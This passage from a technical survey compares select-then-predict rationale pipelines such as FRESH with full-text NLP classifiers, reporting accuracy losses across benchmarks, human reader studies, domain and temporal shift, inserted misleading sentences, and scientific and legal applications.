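| CoS-E, five options | 61.8 | 68.6 | 80.8 | 45.5 |

Restoring the question raised accuracy on CoS-E by 5.6 and 12.2 points. The gain on e-SNLI was only one point, probably because the instructions had asked for self-contained explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that pipelines suit tasks in which part of the text is enough to determine the label, but not tasks that require reasoning beyond it.

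Accuracy was still 7 to 16 points higher with the human explanations alone than with the input alone on all three datasets. This is weak evidence of what a pipeline could achieve, because the writers knew the correct answer and could state it in their explanations, while a real pipeline has to generate the explanation from the input. When a separately trained model generated the explanations, accuracy fell below the input-only score by about 2 points on e-SNLI and 16 on both versions of CoS-E. Part of that drop may have occurred because the classifier had trained only on human explanations.

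Extractive pipelines can avoid the handicap in this experiment by passing the full question to the predictor, as Jain and colleagues did for MultiRC. The predictor would still lack any common sense that the question leaves unstated.

### Teaching the extractor to imitate annotators

Human marks are available for training texts but not for the new texts a pipeline has to classify. The pipeline therefore needs an extractor that has learned to mark texts as annotators do, and the human marks can help only to the extent that the extractor learns to do this well.

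Jain and colleagues tested whether human marks improve FRESH's results on Evidence Inference and MultiRC. They trained a separate extractor on the support model's choices and added the marks for 0%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the training texts. The predictor's score improved slightly on Evidence Inference but not on MultiRC. The same marks considerably improved the results of Lei and colleagues' joint method on Evidence Inference, though these still varied between runs. The marks again had no effect on MultiRC.

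The joint system of Paranjape and colleagues showed the opposite pattern, with a clear gain from human marks on MultiRC and hardly any on Evidence Inference, where many of its preselected windows contained no marked evidence. The difference on MultiRC is harder to explain, but FRESH may have had more trouble learning from the marks because it selected words, while Paranjape and colleagues selected whole sentences, as the annotators had done.

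DeYoung and colleagues trained a pipeline entirely on human marks as a baseline for ERASER. One BERT model, the extractor, learned to recognise marked passages, and another learned to classify from them. For five of the seven datasets, they also report a full-text model based on BERT. The scores are accuracy for CoS-E and macro F1 for the others. The last column gives the F1 score for the overlap between the words the extractor chose and the words annotators marked.

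| Dataset | Full-text model | Supervised pipeline | Accuracy price (points) | Overlap with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.877 | −0.7 | 0.81 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.633 | 2.2 | 0.41 |
| Movies | 0.970 | 0.860 | 11.0 | 0.15 |
| CoS-E | 0.487 | 0.344 | 14.3 | 0.52 |
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.733 | 22.7 | 0.70 |

The comparison is rough because the full-text models had an extra recurrent layer and were trained differently. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, they used older word vectors instead of BERT, so those scores can't be compared fairly.

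On FEVER, the extractor agreed with the annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.81 compared with 0.87), and the pipeline lost no accuracy. On MultiRC, the extractor's agreement with the annotators was only 0.41, compared with 0.75 between annotators. A later experiment by Carton and colleagues showed that the sentences the annotators marked in MultiRC would have helped a BERT model, but the extractor could not find them reliably.

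The 11-point loss on Movies is surprising, because the best versions of FRESH lost only one point without human marks. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that their pipeline may have suffered from selecting only whole sentences. The training marks also cover far less of each review than the exhaustive test marks do, so training did little to encourage the extractor to select much text. Selecting less text also lowers its overlap score.

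DeYoung and colleagues may also have increased the loss by training the predictor on human-marked passages, since it had to classify the extractor's selections at test time. In FRESH, the predictor trains on the extractor's output and can adapt to its mistakes. Training on human marks could be especially harmful on e-SNLI, where the predictor can learn to infer the label from the position of the marks. The extractor can then mislead it by marking a word in the wrong sentence. That would explain how the pipeline lost 22.7 points even though the overlap with human marks was fairly high.

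In the ERASER version of Lei and colleagues' joint method, human marks changed the score by at most 1.4 points on any dataset. The marks often made the rationales more like the annotators' own, but DeYoung and colleagues saw no strong connection between this similarity and accuracy.

In a follow-up study, Carton and colleagues tried to make better use of the marks. They penalized missing words more than superfluous ones, selected whole sentences, and ignored training rationales that misled the model. Their methods improved accuracy by 3% on MultiRC compared with both full-text BERT and a conventional supervised system, but by only 0.4% on e-SNLI. Another change gives the predictor the whole text and flags the words the extractor selected. A system with that change is no longer faithful by construction, so not all of the gains show what a predictor could achieve from rationales alone.

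Collecting marks also takes time and money. For the exhaustive marks in ERASER, annotators needed about five minutes per film review, and medical professionals needed 31 minutes per trial article, at an average cost of 13 dollars. The extra work can be much smaller if the same person assigns the label and marks the evidence in one pass.

Metzner and colleagues compared collecting highlights with labeling more documents. They started with 87,252 labeled reports and an accuracy of 0.885. Adding 96,679 highlights as extra training examples raised accuracy to 0.888, which is within the margin of error, while adding the same number of labeled reports raised it to 0.903. With a more elaborate model, the highlights raised accuracy from 0.900 to 0.904 and the additional reports raised it to 0.908. The researchers recommend labeling more reports if accuracy is the goal. However, their models read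 whole reports at test time, so the result does not show how useful the highlights would be for training an extractor.

*A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (2022) found almost no experiments that compare ways of learning from human marks, so builders have little other guidance on how best to use them.

### People as predictors

Jain and colleagues also replaced the predictor with people. They drew 100 test texts each from Movies and MultiRC and prepared several snippets of each text. Some snippets were selected by the best versions of FRESH and of Lei and colleagues' method, some were passages that annotators had marked, and some were random selections of the same length, used as a control. Three crowd workers read each snippet and chose a label, and the majority vote became the prediction. The workers also rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and the readability of the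 text from 1 to 5. For MultiRC, they saw the question and the proposed answer along with the snippet.

The table gives the share of texts that the workers labeled correctly.

| Source of the snippet | Movies, one span | Movies, scattered words | MultiRC, one span | MultiRC, scattered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Lei and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
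| Random | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

With the annotators' marks, the workers reached 0.99 on Movies and 0.87 on MultiRC.

Film reviews are so redundant that a random span of 30% usually contains enough opinion for a person to recognise the verdict. Better selection could improve on random spans by at most 16 points, and FRESH gained eight. With 100 texts, the standard error of this difference is between four and five points, so the gain could be due to chance. A high score on Movies is therefore weak evidence that an extractor has chosen well, whether the reader is a person or a model.

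Scattered words are a stricter test of the extractor. At the same length, random words left the workers only 15 points above guessing, because isolated words give little evidence of the verdict. With the words FRESH chose, they scored 22 points higher than with random words, far more than chance would explain. They also rated these words much more readable than random ones (3.63 versus 2.07). High importance scores probably tend to occur close together, so top-k selection keeps many phrases intact.

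On MultiRC, the same control casts doubt on the extractor. Always answering "false" would be right 57% of the time on the full test set. Readers shown a random span were about eight points more accurate than that, and the FRESH span added only another four points, which is well within the margin of error. The text marked by annotators raised accuracy 18 points above the FRESH result, even though it was slightly shorter on average (18% of the passage compared with 20%). This gap is selection loss almost by definition, because the readers were the same, the lengths were similar, and only the choice of text differed.

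For the trained models, the best version of FRESH lost only one point on MultiRC. Together with the human results, this suggests that the pipeline lost so little because the full-input model made poor use of the passage. A model that used the full passage better could lose more when limited to the same snippets, so the accuracy loss on MultiRC could grow as models improve, unless the extractors improve too.

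Jain and colleagues did not ask anyone to label the full texts, so their study does not measure how much accuracy people lose by reading only the selected spans. The nearest substitute for a full-text score is readers' accuracy on the text that annotators marked. On Movies, that accuracy was within one point of perfect, so readers given the FRESH spans lost about seven or eight points compared with reading the whole review. On MultiRC, a person with the whole passage might do better or worse than the 0.87 that readers scored on the marked text.

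The study also bears on learning loss. If people had done much better than the trained predictor on the same kind of snippets, the predictor would have been wasting information. On MultiRC they scored about the same, at 0.69 and 0.67. On Movies the predictor did somewhat better, scoring 0.94 on both types of snippet, while people scored 0.92 and 0.87. The models' scores are macro F1 on the full test set, so small differences mean little. These results therefore give no sign that the FRESH predictors left much evidence unused.

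They also rule out the crudest form of label leakage on Movies, but not the milder form in which the extractor keeps the praise from a mixed review and drops the complaints.

Workers' confidence was a poor guide to whether a MultiRC snippet contained the evidence. It averaged 2.90 for spans chosen by Lei and colleagues' method, where they were right 57% of the time, and 2.78 for FRESH spans, where they were right 69% of the time. It was clearly higher only for spans marked by annotators, at 3.50. On a task like MultiRC, people who classify documents would often miss the evidence without noticing if they read only the extracted snippets, which Jain and colleagues suggest as a way to save time.

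### Short snippets and scattered words

Word order seems to matter more to people than to models on simple classification tasks. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) compared a recurrent network with attention to a linear classifier that ignores word order. On full texts, the linear classifier scored 3.6 points lower on SST, 2.8 lower on IMDB and 0.7 lower on AG News. A trained predictor can therefore do nearly as well with a list of well-chosen words as with a passage, whereas the workers did better with spans in most comparisons.

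Treviso and Martins used a linear classifier as a "layperson" that receives a few words from a text and guesses the label another classifier gave the whole text. A guess counts as correct if it matches that label, even when the label is wrong, so the share of correct guesses measures how well the words convey the classifier's decision rather than its accuracy. They chose a simple model because, they argued, a more powerful layperson could do well even with bad explanations. The same objection applies to FRESH, which uses a full BERT model to evaluate its rationales.

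They also trained a system to choose the words jointly with the layperson. To keep the two from developing a private code, they barred the selector from using function words such as "the" and reduced its access to the classifier's decision to 20% of the time by the end of training. Explanations from this joint training gave strong results on text classification in their tests with people. Joint training can evidently produce words that are meaningful to human readers if it blocks the easiest codes.

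People may also need longer snippets than models do. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) describes an experiment in which people guessed a model's label for film reviews from rationales of different lengths. When the rationale was 10% of the review, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for random words. Their performance began to level off only at about 40% of the text. BERT predictors trained by Chrysostomou and Aletras scored almost 88 on IMDB reviews cut to five tokens. The two experiments used different extractors and involved predicting different labels, so the exact gap means little. But a builder who shortens rationales until the predictor's accuracy begins to fall may end up with snippets that people checking the predictor's decisions cannot interpret.

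## Tests on new domains, later data and distracting text

Nearly all the accuracy losses so far were measured on test texts of the same kind as the training texts. In practice, a classifier often has to handle texts from another source or a later year, where selection could help or hurt. An extractor that keeps "excellent" and drops an actor's name removes a word that is linked to the label only in the training data, so the predictor might transfer better than a model that uses the full text. But an extractor trained on restaurant reviews may select words like "delicious" and miss the ones that matter in a film review, which a full-text model would still receive. The data processing inequality can't settle which effect is larger, because it concerns predictors that are ideal for the test texts.

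### Reviews from another domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras trained FRESH pipelines on six review datasets and tested them on other datasets without retraining. SST, IMDB and Yelp form one group and the three Amazon datasets another. They tested each pipeline on the other two datasets in its group, which makes 12 pairs. The scores are macro F1 with top-k selection, averaged over five seeds.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full-input model | Scaled attention | Accuracy price (points) | DeepLift | Accuracy price (points) |
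|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | IMDB | 84.3 | 81.8 | 2.5 | 64.0 | 20.3 |
| SST | Yelp | 87.9 | 88.1 | −0.2 | 75.4 | 12.5 |
| IMDB | SST | 85.8 | 80.9 | 4.9 | 70.1 | 15.7 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 91.0 | 87.8 | 3.2 | 79.4 | 11.6 |
| Yelp | SST | 86.8 | 59.3 | 27.5 | 67.2 | 19.6 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 88.6 | 78.0 | 10.6 | 66.6 | 22.0 |
| Digital music | Musical instruments | 61.2 | 58.0 | 3.2 | 57.4 | 3.8 |
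| Digital music | Pantry products | 64.6 | 59.1 | 5.5 | 56.5 | 8.1 |
| Pantry products | Digital music | 59.5 | 57.7 | 1.8 | 56.2 | 3.3 |
| Pantry products | Musical instruments | 64.5 | 63.8 | 0.7 | 63.6 | 0.9 |
| Musical instruments | Digital music | 61.3 | 60.0 | 1.3 | 57.8 | 3.5 |
| Musical instruments | Pantry products | 68.2 | 64.5 | 3.7 | 63.1 | 5.1 |

With scaled attention, the average loss over the 12 pairs is 5.4 points, compared with 2.9 points on the training domains. The two pairs trained on Yelp account for the whole increase. The average over the other ten pairs is 2.7 points, so the loss usually stayed about the same when the domain changed.

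DeepLift did much worse, losing 17 points on average across the six pairs of film and restaurant reviews, although on the training domains it had lost less than a point more than scaled attention. An importance method chosen for its score on the training domains can therefore fail on new ones. Sufficiency is also an unreliable guide, since its rank correlation with the predictors' scores was 0.90 from SST to Yelp but −0.67 from Yelp to SST.

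### Why the Yelp pipeline failed on SST

One possible cause is the length of the rationales, which Chrysostomou and Aletras reset to the average for the target dataset. The Yelp predictor had learned from about 15 tokens per review but now received about three per SST sentence. The opposite change, from three tokens to 15, did no harm. Resetting the length also requires the builder to know a suitable length for the new texts, which they may not in practice.

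The extractor also seems to have selected the wrong words. In the SST sentence "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the support models trained on film reviews gave weight to "funny", while the one trained on Yelp focused mostly on "behavior", a word more relevant to reviews of service. At a rationale length of 20%, the support models trained on Yelp and on SST agreed on only 31% of the tokens they selected from SST sentences, compared with about 21% for random selection.

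However, low agreement is not a reliable warning. With input-times-gradient, the two models agreed on 61% of the tokens, yet it generally produced poor predictors. Chrysostomou and Aletras take the low agreement of the better methods as a sign that those methods depend less on spurious patterns. A simpler explanation is that a method can consistently select the same useless words, which Chrysostomou and Aletras partly concede when they note that the gradient methods did badly even on the training domains.

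The failed pipeline was also overconfident. Its expected calibration error on SST was 33.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the full-input model. FRESH with scaled attention had a higher calibration error than the full-input model on all 12 pairs, so its confidence scores would have been little help to users in spotting wrong predictions.

Li and colleagues repeated these tests with their more robustly trained support model. With scaled attention, the Yelp pipeline scored 82.0 on SST, compared with 85.3 for the full-input model. They used the same set-up as the earlier tests, including the rationale lengths, so short rationales alone can't explain the earlier collapse. The average loss over the 12 pairs was only 1.0 point, and the predictor beat the full-input model on five of them. For example, the SST pipeline scored 86.3 on IMDB, compared with 83.4 for the full-input model. These results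 are the strongest support for the idea that selection removes domain-specific noise.

Other differences in training may have contributed to the gain, though. Li and colleagues probably didn't rerun the baseline, since their scores for ordinary support models are identical to those of Chrysostomou and Aletras. Their scores for integrated gradients and input-times-gradient also match in every row, which suggests a copying error. The new training did not help every importance method. With plain attention, the score for models trained on Yelp and tested on SST fell from 69.8 to 58.1.

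### What "no significant difference" means here

Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude from significance tests that select-then-predict models perform comparably to full-text models in new domains. FRESH with scaled attention or DeepLift showed no significant difference from the full-text model on five of the 12 pairs, and HardKuma, the jointly trained method, showed none on nine.

Finding no significant difference over five seeds does not show that two models are equally good, because unstable training makes a real difference harder to detect. When HardKuma moved from SST to IMDB, it scored 6.2 points below its full-text counterpart, but its standard deviation over the five runs was 15.1 points. That result is compatible with no loss and with a loss of more than 20 points, yet it counts among the nine results with no significant difference.

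The count for FRESH is doubtful for a different reason. Three of the five differences, including the 3.2-point one from digital music to musical instruments, would be significant under an ordinary t-test on the printed averages and standard deviations.

HardKuma was also compared with a weaker full-text model, because both were LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. After training on IMDB, the full-text LSTM scored 41.0 on Yelp, below the 50 or so expected from guessing. HardKuma scored 47.2, also below chance, so its higher score is not evidence of useful transfer. In absolute terms, FRESH with scaled attention scored higher than HardKuma on 11 of the 12 pairs. The exception was again Yelp to SST, where HardKuma reached 72.4.

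### Later data from the same source

Language and topics also change over time within a single source. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, trained classifiers on older texts and tested them on texts from the same period and from two later periods. For AG News, the training texts run from August 2004 to December 2006, and the later test sets cover 2007 and the first weeks of 2008. They also used Yelp and two Amazon datasets, as well as X-FACT, in which the model rates how true a short statement is, and FactCheck, in which it separates truthful stories from misinformation.

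FRESH used BERT, scaled attention and the top 20% of tokens. Each cell lists three values of either macro F1 or the accuracy given up, for the training period, the first later period and the last period, in that order. All values are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Full-input model | FRESH | Accuracy price (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.1 / 87.5 / 85.5 | 87.0 / 84.6 / 83.3 | 2.1 / 2.9 / 2.2 |
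| Yelp | 60.3 / 59.2 / 61.0 | 56.5 / 55.0 / 58.5 | 3.8 / 4.2 / 2.5 |
| FactCheck | 71.1 / 70.6 / 73.5 | 71.8 / 72.1 / 74.2 | −0.7 / −1.5 / −0.7 |
| X-FACT | 38.2 / 37.4 / 38.2 | 32.5 / 32.6 / 30.0 | 5.7 / 4.8 / 8.2 |
| Digital music | 69.3 / 63.7 / 58.2 | 63.6 / 52.5 / 50.2 | 5.7 / 11.2 / 8.0 |
| Pantry products | 69.6 / 68.2 / 68.1 | 62.2 / 58.9 / 57.8 | 7.4 / 9.3 / 10.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that time affects FRESH with scaled attention no more than it affects the full-text model. This holds for AG News, Yelp and FactCheck but not for the two Amazon datasets. On pantry products, the full-text model lost 1.5 points between the first and last periods, while FRESH lost 4.4. Across all six datasets, FRESH trailed the full-text model by an average of 4.0 points in the first period and about 5 in both later periods.

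The importance method again mattered as much as the change in the data. On digital music, DeepLift beat the full-input model by 1.6 points in the training period and lost at most 2.0 points later. On pantry products, it lost 15 to 17 points in every period.

On FactCheck, FRESH scored slightly higher than the full-text model in all three periods, but by less than the full-text model's standard deviation between runs. Zhao and colleagues also measured how well a FRESH predictor could reproduce the full-text model's labels, right or wrong. With scaled attention, agreement on FactCheck was nearly perfect in every period, although the full-text model scored only 71 to 74. The rationales evidently convey the full-text model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. This could be label leakage, or both models may rely on the same words. Either would explain why the pipeline's scores and the full-text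 model's scores change similarly over time on this dataset.

On FactCheck, the extractor often chose words such as "web", "site" and "published" in the training period, and "video", "social" and "post" in the last period. Zhao and colleagues treat this change as a sign that the extractor adapts to new forms of misinformation. However, these words may indicate where a story appeared more than whether it is true, so an extractor that selects them could be relying on a shortcut.

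The study also covers HardKuma and SPECTRA, a joint method that finds its selection by solving an optimisation problem instead of sampling. Both used LSTMs, as did the full-text model they were compared with. In the training period, HardKuma scored 9.9 points below that model on average and SPECTRA 11.6, and both scored about 9.5 below it in the last period. The gap didn't grow, but some of the models already scored so low that they couldn't fall much further. HardKuma scored 9.9 on X-FACT in the training period with no variation between five runs, probably because it always gave the same label.

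### Adding a misleading sentence

Selection should help most when someone adds text that is irrelevant to the right answer, because an extractor can leave it out. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this by adding text that was absent from the training data. Random words or an arbitrary Wikipedia sentence lowered scores by only one or two points, for both full-text and selecting models. The harder test added a sentence that resembles evidence for the wrong label. For the FEVER claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the document. To favourable reviews of a beer's appearance, they added sentences such as "The tea looks horrible."

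For the selecting models in this experiment, Chen and colleagues used SPECTRA and the information bottleneck system of Paranjape and colleagues, both with BERT. Both are jointly trained, unlike decoupled pipelines such as FRESH. The table gives the accuracy of the information bottleneck system, averaged over misleading sentences at the start and the end of the text.

| Dataset | Full-input model, original text | Full-input model, with misleading sentence | Information bottleneck, original text | Information bottleneck, with misleading sentence | Change in accuracy price (points) |
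|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 | 77.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 | 2.9 to −4.7 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 5.3 to −0.6 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 | 59.5 | 93.8 | 88.0 | 0.0 to −28.5 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 | 79.3 | 94.0 | 59.3 | 5.5 to 20.0 |

In the beer test, adding one irrelevant sentence about tea pushed the full-input model below the 68.9% it would get by always giving the more common label, while the selecting model lost 5.8 points. On MultiRC, the selecting model's smaller drop is much weaker evidence of robustness, mainly because it had less accuracy to lose. It started 5.3 points behind the full-input model and finished 0.6 ahead.

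The hotel reviews show how the protection fails. The task was to judge cleanliness, and the added sentence could be "My car is dirty". The extractor selected "dirty" or "clean" from such sentences 98.5% of the time, but "old" or "new" only half the time. It had learned to select words about cleanliness, whatever they described. On beer reviews, the extractor selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from the sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time.

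The position of the misleading sentence also matters. On SQuAD, a dataset in which models find answers to questions in a passage, the information bottleneck system's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came last and to 40.9 when it came first.

Training with human marks made the extractor easier to mislead, because an extractor that has learned what evidence looks like will also select text that only resembles it. On MultiRC, the system selected the added sentence 58.7% of the time when trained with marks and 35.8% without them. On FEVER, the marks raised accuracy on the original texts from 87.8 to 90.2 but lowered it on the altered texts from 82.6 to 81.4.

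Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalised the extractor for selecting them. On FEVER, this raised the information bottleneck system's accuracy on texts with misleading sentences from 82.6 to 87.0 and barely affected its accuracy on original texts. They applied the same idea to a full-text model that also learned to predict human marks, which can identify the misleading sentence but still takes it as input, and accuracy rose only from 77.1 to 78.7.

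FRESH may offer less protection than these joint systems. Its support model is an ordinary full-text classifier, the kind that the sentence about tea badly misled. If "horrible" changes the support model's prediction, a good importance method should give the word a high score, and the extractor would then pass it to the final classifier. Noisy importance scores might be safer, but only because they could miss the word by chance.

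*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) shows that added trigger text can make select-then-predict models choose different rationales even when their predictions stay the same, so accuracy alone doesn't measure all the damage. Adversarial training, which makes predictions more robust, did not significantly protect the rationales on Movies or MultiRC. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) covers 19 datasets from outside the training distribution, but its models write a label and a free-text explanation together, so its results don't show how much accuracy models lose by reading only a snippet.

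### When robustness repays the price

Suppose selection costs c points on ordinary texts and gains g points on altered ones. The two balance when the share of altered texts is

s = c / (c + g)

For the information bottleneck system on FEVER, c is 2.9 and g is 4.7, so selection helps overall only if more than 38% of the documents contain a misleading sentence. On MultiRC, the threshold is 90%. Selection doesn't lower accuracy on beer reviews even when there are no misleading sentences, while on hotel reviews it doesn't help however many documents contain one. If both FEVER models train with human marks and inserted Wikipedia sentences, the FEVER threshold falls to about 20%.

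By the same calculation, selection rarely improves overall accuracy when the domain changes. With an ordinary support model and scaled attention, FRESH gained on only one of the 12 pairs, by 0.2 points. With the support model of Li and colleagues, the SST pipeline loses 0.8 points on SST and gains 2.4 on Yelp, so it would be more accurate overall if more than a quarter of the texts were restaurant reviews. The IMDB pipeline, trained the same way, loses 2.4 points on IMDB and gains only 0.1 on Yelp.

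Misleading sentences are probably common only where someone has a reason to write them, such as a seller trying to get past a review filter. A seller who knows that the filter selects words about cleanliness can add a sentence about a clean car. On the hotel reviews, sentences like this hurt the select-then-predict model more than the model that read the full text.

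## Pipelines in specialist applications and with large language models

Scientific papers, court cases and retrieved web pages are often longer than the benchmark texts, and the meaning of a sentence in them may depend on another part of the document. Many systems built for such texts select passages to reduce computation or improve accuracy, not to explain their predictions. They still provide evidence about how much accuracy is lost through selection, because their developers compare performance on the selected text with performance on the whole document.

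### Checking scientific claims

*Fact or Fiction* (2020) introduced SciFact, a set of 1,409 claims about biomedical research. A system has to determine whether an abstract supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information to decide, and identify the sentences that contain the evidence. The baseline, VeriSci, is a decoupled pipeline. One RoBERTa model reads each sentence alongside the claim and selects the relevant ones, and another assigns the label from the claim and the selected sentences. Unlike FRESH, VeriSci learns from human-marked rationales, which usually consist of a single sentence.

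Given the right abstracts, VeriSci had an F1 score of 74.7 for recognising which of them support or refute a claim. With human-marked sentences in place of the ones it selected, the score rose to 83.3, so imperfect selection lowered it by about nine points. VeriSci's developers also tried a labelling model that read whole abstracts with Longformer, a Transformer for long inputs. They give no score but report that it was not competitive with the pipeline, probably because it had trouble finding the relevant information. The training set has only 809 claims, so a shortage of data may again have favoured a labelling model that reads only selected sentences.

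The developers also ran a control of the kind missing for MultiRC. A model given only the claim was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the same model with the marked sentences. Always answering "supports" would be right for about 41% of the test claims, so a claim's label is hard to predict from its wording alone.

In *MultiVerS*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) argue for reading the whole abstract. Their model encodes the claim and abstract together with Longformer, then predicts both the label and the evidence sentences, so the label can depend on any part of the abstract. On average, MultiVerS scored 11% higher than two earlier systems when it could train on all the claims, but those systems also used different encoders and training data.

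Wadden and colleagues made a fairer comparison by building a pipeline from two Longformers, one to select sentences and one to label the claim from them. They tested it on SciFact and two datasets of COVID-19 claims, after first training both models on other datasets. Each cell gives the whole-abstract model's F1 score, the pipeline's F1 score and, in parentheses, the pipeline's loss in points.

| Dataset | No training claims from the dataset | 45 training claims | All training claims |
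|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer | 30.7 / 3.2 (27.5) | 54.7 / 52.8 (1.9) | 77.6 / 78.4 (−0.8) |
| COVIDFact | 47.2 / 19.0 (28.2) | 69.7 / 68.3 (1.4) | 77.3 / 77.6 (−0.3) |
| SciFact | 46.7 / 22.5 (24.2) | 63.3 / 53.0 (10.3) | 72.5 / 70.9 (1.6) |

With all the training claims, the pipeline lost almost nothing. The scores come from single runs on 230 to 313 claims per dataset, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. Reading the whole abstract therefore seems to account for little of the 11% improvement over earlier systems.

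The large losses in the first column come more specifically from training the pipeline on unreliable rationales. One of the other datasets had labels but no marked sentences. The whole-abstract model could be trained on the labels alone, but the pipeline also needed rationales, so Wadden and colleagues used the sentences most similar to each claim. When they checked this rule on data with human marks, the most similar sentence was a marked one less than half the time. The resulting pipeline rarely labelled an abstract as supporting or refuting a claim. On SciFact, 81% of those labels were correct, but the pipeline found only 13% of the abstracts that did support or refute a claim. FRESH wouldn't need this workaround, though Wadden and colleagues did not test it.

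### Sentences that depend on their context

A sentence can contain the decisive finding but be impossible to judge without its context. In one of Wadden and colleagues' examples, the claim is that errors in giving drugs through a peripheral vein are most common with bolus doses, which deliver the drug all at once. The evidence sentence reports that most errors occurred with bolus doses, but only an earlier sentence explains that the study was about intravenous drugs. In another example, an abstract reports no evidence to discourage the use of ibuprofen, but the marked sentence omits that this concerns patients with COVID-19. In a similar case from *Fact or Fiction*, which VeriSci got wrong, the claim is about infants on diets low in saturated fat, but the evidence sentence mentions only "the intervention group".

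Wadden and colleagues sorted 128 claim-abstract pairs from SciFact by whether the marked sentences were sufficient on their own. They also tested a hybrid model trained to label whole abstracts but given only the selected sentences at test time. They reported the results as F1 scores.

| Model | 82 pairs with self-contained evidence | 46 pairs with context-dependent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on whole abstracts | 84.5 | 72.7 |
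| Pipeline, trained and tested on sentences | 90.7 | 70.0 |
| Trained on whole abstracts, tested on sentences | 68.7 | 23.1 |

The pipeline did better than the whole-abstract model on self-contained evidence and only slightly worse on context-dependent evidence. Both models gave the right verdict on 28 of the 46 context-dependent pairs, but the precision figures imply six wrong verdicts for the pipeline and three for the whole-abstract model.

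The hybrid model gave a verdict on only six of these 46 pairs, and all six were correct. It labeled the evidence insufficient for most of the others, which is reasonable when the sentence omits the drug or the disease. Wadden and colleagues conclude that the pipeline had in effect learned to make predictions from insufficient evidence.

This is another reason not to treat a small loss of accuracy as proof of a good rationale. A predictor trained on fragments can learn to assume that the missing context matches the claim. That assumption usually holds on SciFact, because the claims come from sentences that cite these abstracts, but it would fail for a claim about tablets checked against the sentence on bolus doses. FRESH's predictors also train on fragments and could learn similar assumptions. Not every omission matters, however. Neither the pipeline nor the whole-abstract model did worse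 when the selected sentences used an acronym without defining it.

One compromise is to keep some of the context of the selected sentences. *A Paragraph-level Multi-task Learning Model for Scientific Fact-Verification* (2020) reports that a pipeline scored 76.6 on the SciFact development set and a joint model scored 79.8. Wadden and colleagues describe the joint model as encoding the whole abstract first and then passing on the vectors of the selected sentences. These vectors contain information from the other sentences, so the rationales are not faithful by construction.

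A larger predictor may also reduce the loss. VerT5erini, a pipeline with 5.6 billion parameters, scored 81.7 on SciFact when given the right abstracts, compared with 80.9 for MultiVerS, which has 440 million. Wadden and colleagues estimated human performance by scoring one annotator against another, and found an F1 of 89.1 for verdicts but only 67.4 for the choice of sentences. Experts often pick different sentences to justify the same verdict, so a pipeline's selection can differ from the annotators' and still be adequate evidence.

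### Human rights cases

*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) studies 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each case lists its facts in numbered paragraphs. A model uses these paragraphs to predict which of 40 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicants accuse a state of violating, and selects the paragraphs that support its prediction.

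The system built by Chalkidis and colleagues couples selection and prediction, and all its components train together. A shared BERT encoder turns each paragraph into a vector, and two further layers mix the vectors of different paragraphs before the system discards the unselected paragraphs and predicts from the rest. A selected paragraph's vector can therefore contain information from the discarded ones. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that some information probably leaks in this way.

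With a target of selecting about 30% of the paragraphs, the system had a micro-F1 score between 68.1 and 70.5, depending on the training objective. A model that used all the paragraphs scored 73.7, so the loss was 3.2 to 5.6 points. Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all the articles, so common accusations count for more. The best version had an extra training objective that rewarded choosing paragraphs that worked better than a random selection. A strict pipeline would have to encode the selected paragraphs again without the others, and might lose more.

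The paragraphs the system normally discards also contained much of the evidence. Using only those paragraphs, it still scored between 55.9 and 59.6, compared with 30.8 for random guessing. Some of this may come from mixing paragraph vectors. But case files probably repeat their main facts, much like the pathology reports in the clinical study by Metzner and colleagues, where a model trained without the highlighted phrases did almost as well.

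The selected paragraphs exposed a weakness that a score of 70 would not have revealed. A legal expert found that the models treated references to health problems and medical examinations as support for accusations of torture, even without concrete evidence.

### Finding hypotheses and statistics in full articles

Large language models can process a whole scientific article at once, but they don't necessarily use it well. In *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026) tested four of them on 2,257 articles from the social and behavioural sciences, with an average length of about 18,000 tokens. Given a finding from the abstract, the model has to extract the matching hypothesis from the body, and then the statistical result that supports or refutes that hypothesis. Both tasks require the model to return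 text instead of a label, but selected text can be compared with full text in the same way as in classification.

Koneru and colleagues used a version of BERT to retrieve the paragraphs closest in meaning to the finding. In some runs, a language model then reranked 30 candidates and kept the best five. They also trained a retriever to distinguish paragraphs that discuss the same topic but serve different purposes, such as stating a hypothesis and describing a method. In a final condition, the model received only the paragraph that annotators had marked.

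The table shows F1 scores averaged over the four models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash also listed separately for the statistical results.

| Text supplied | Hypothesis | Statistical result | Statistical result, Gemini only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 5 retrieved paragraphs | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 10 retrieved paragraphs | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 20 retrieved paragraphs | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
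| 5 paragraphs after reranking | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
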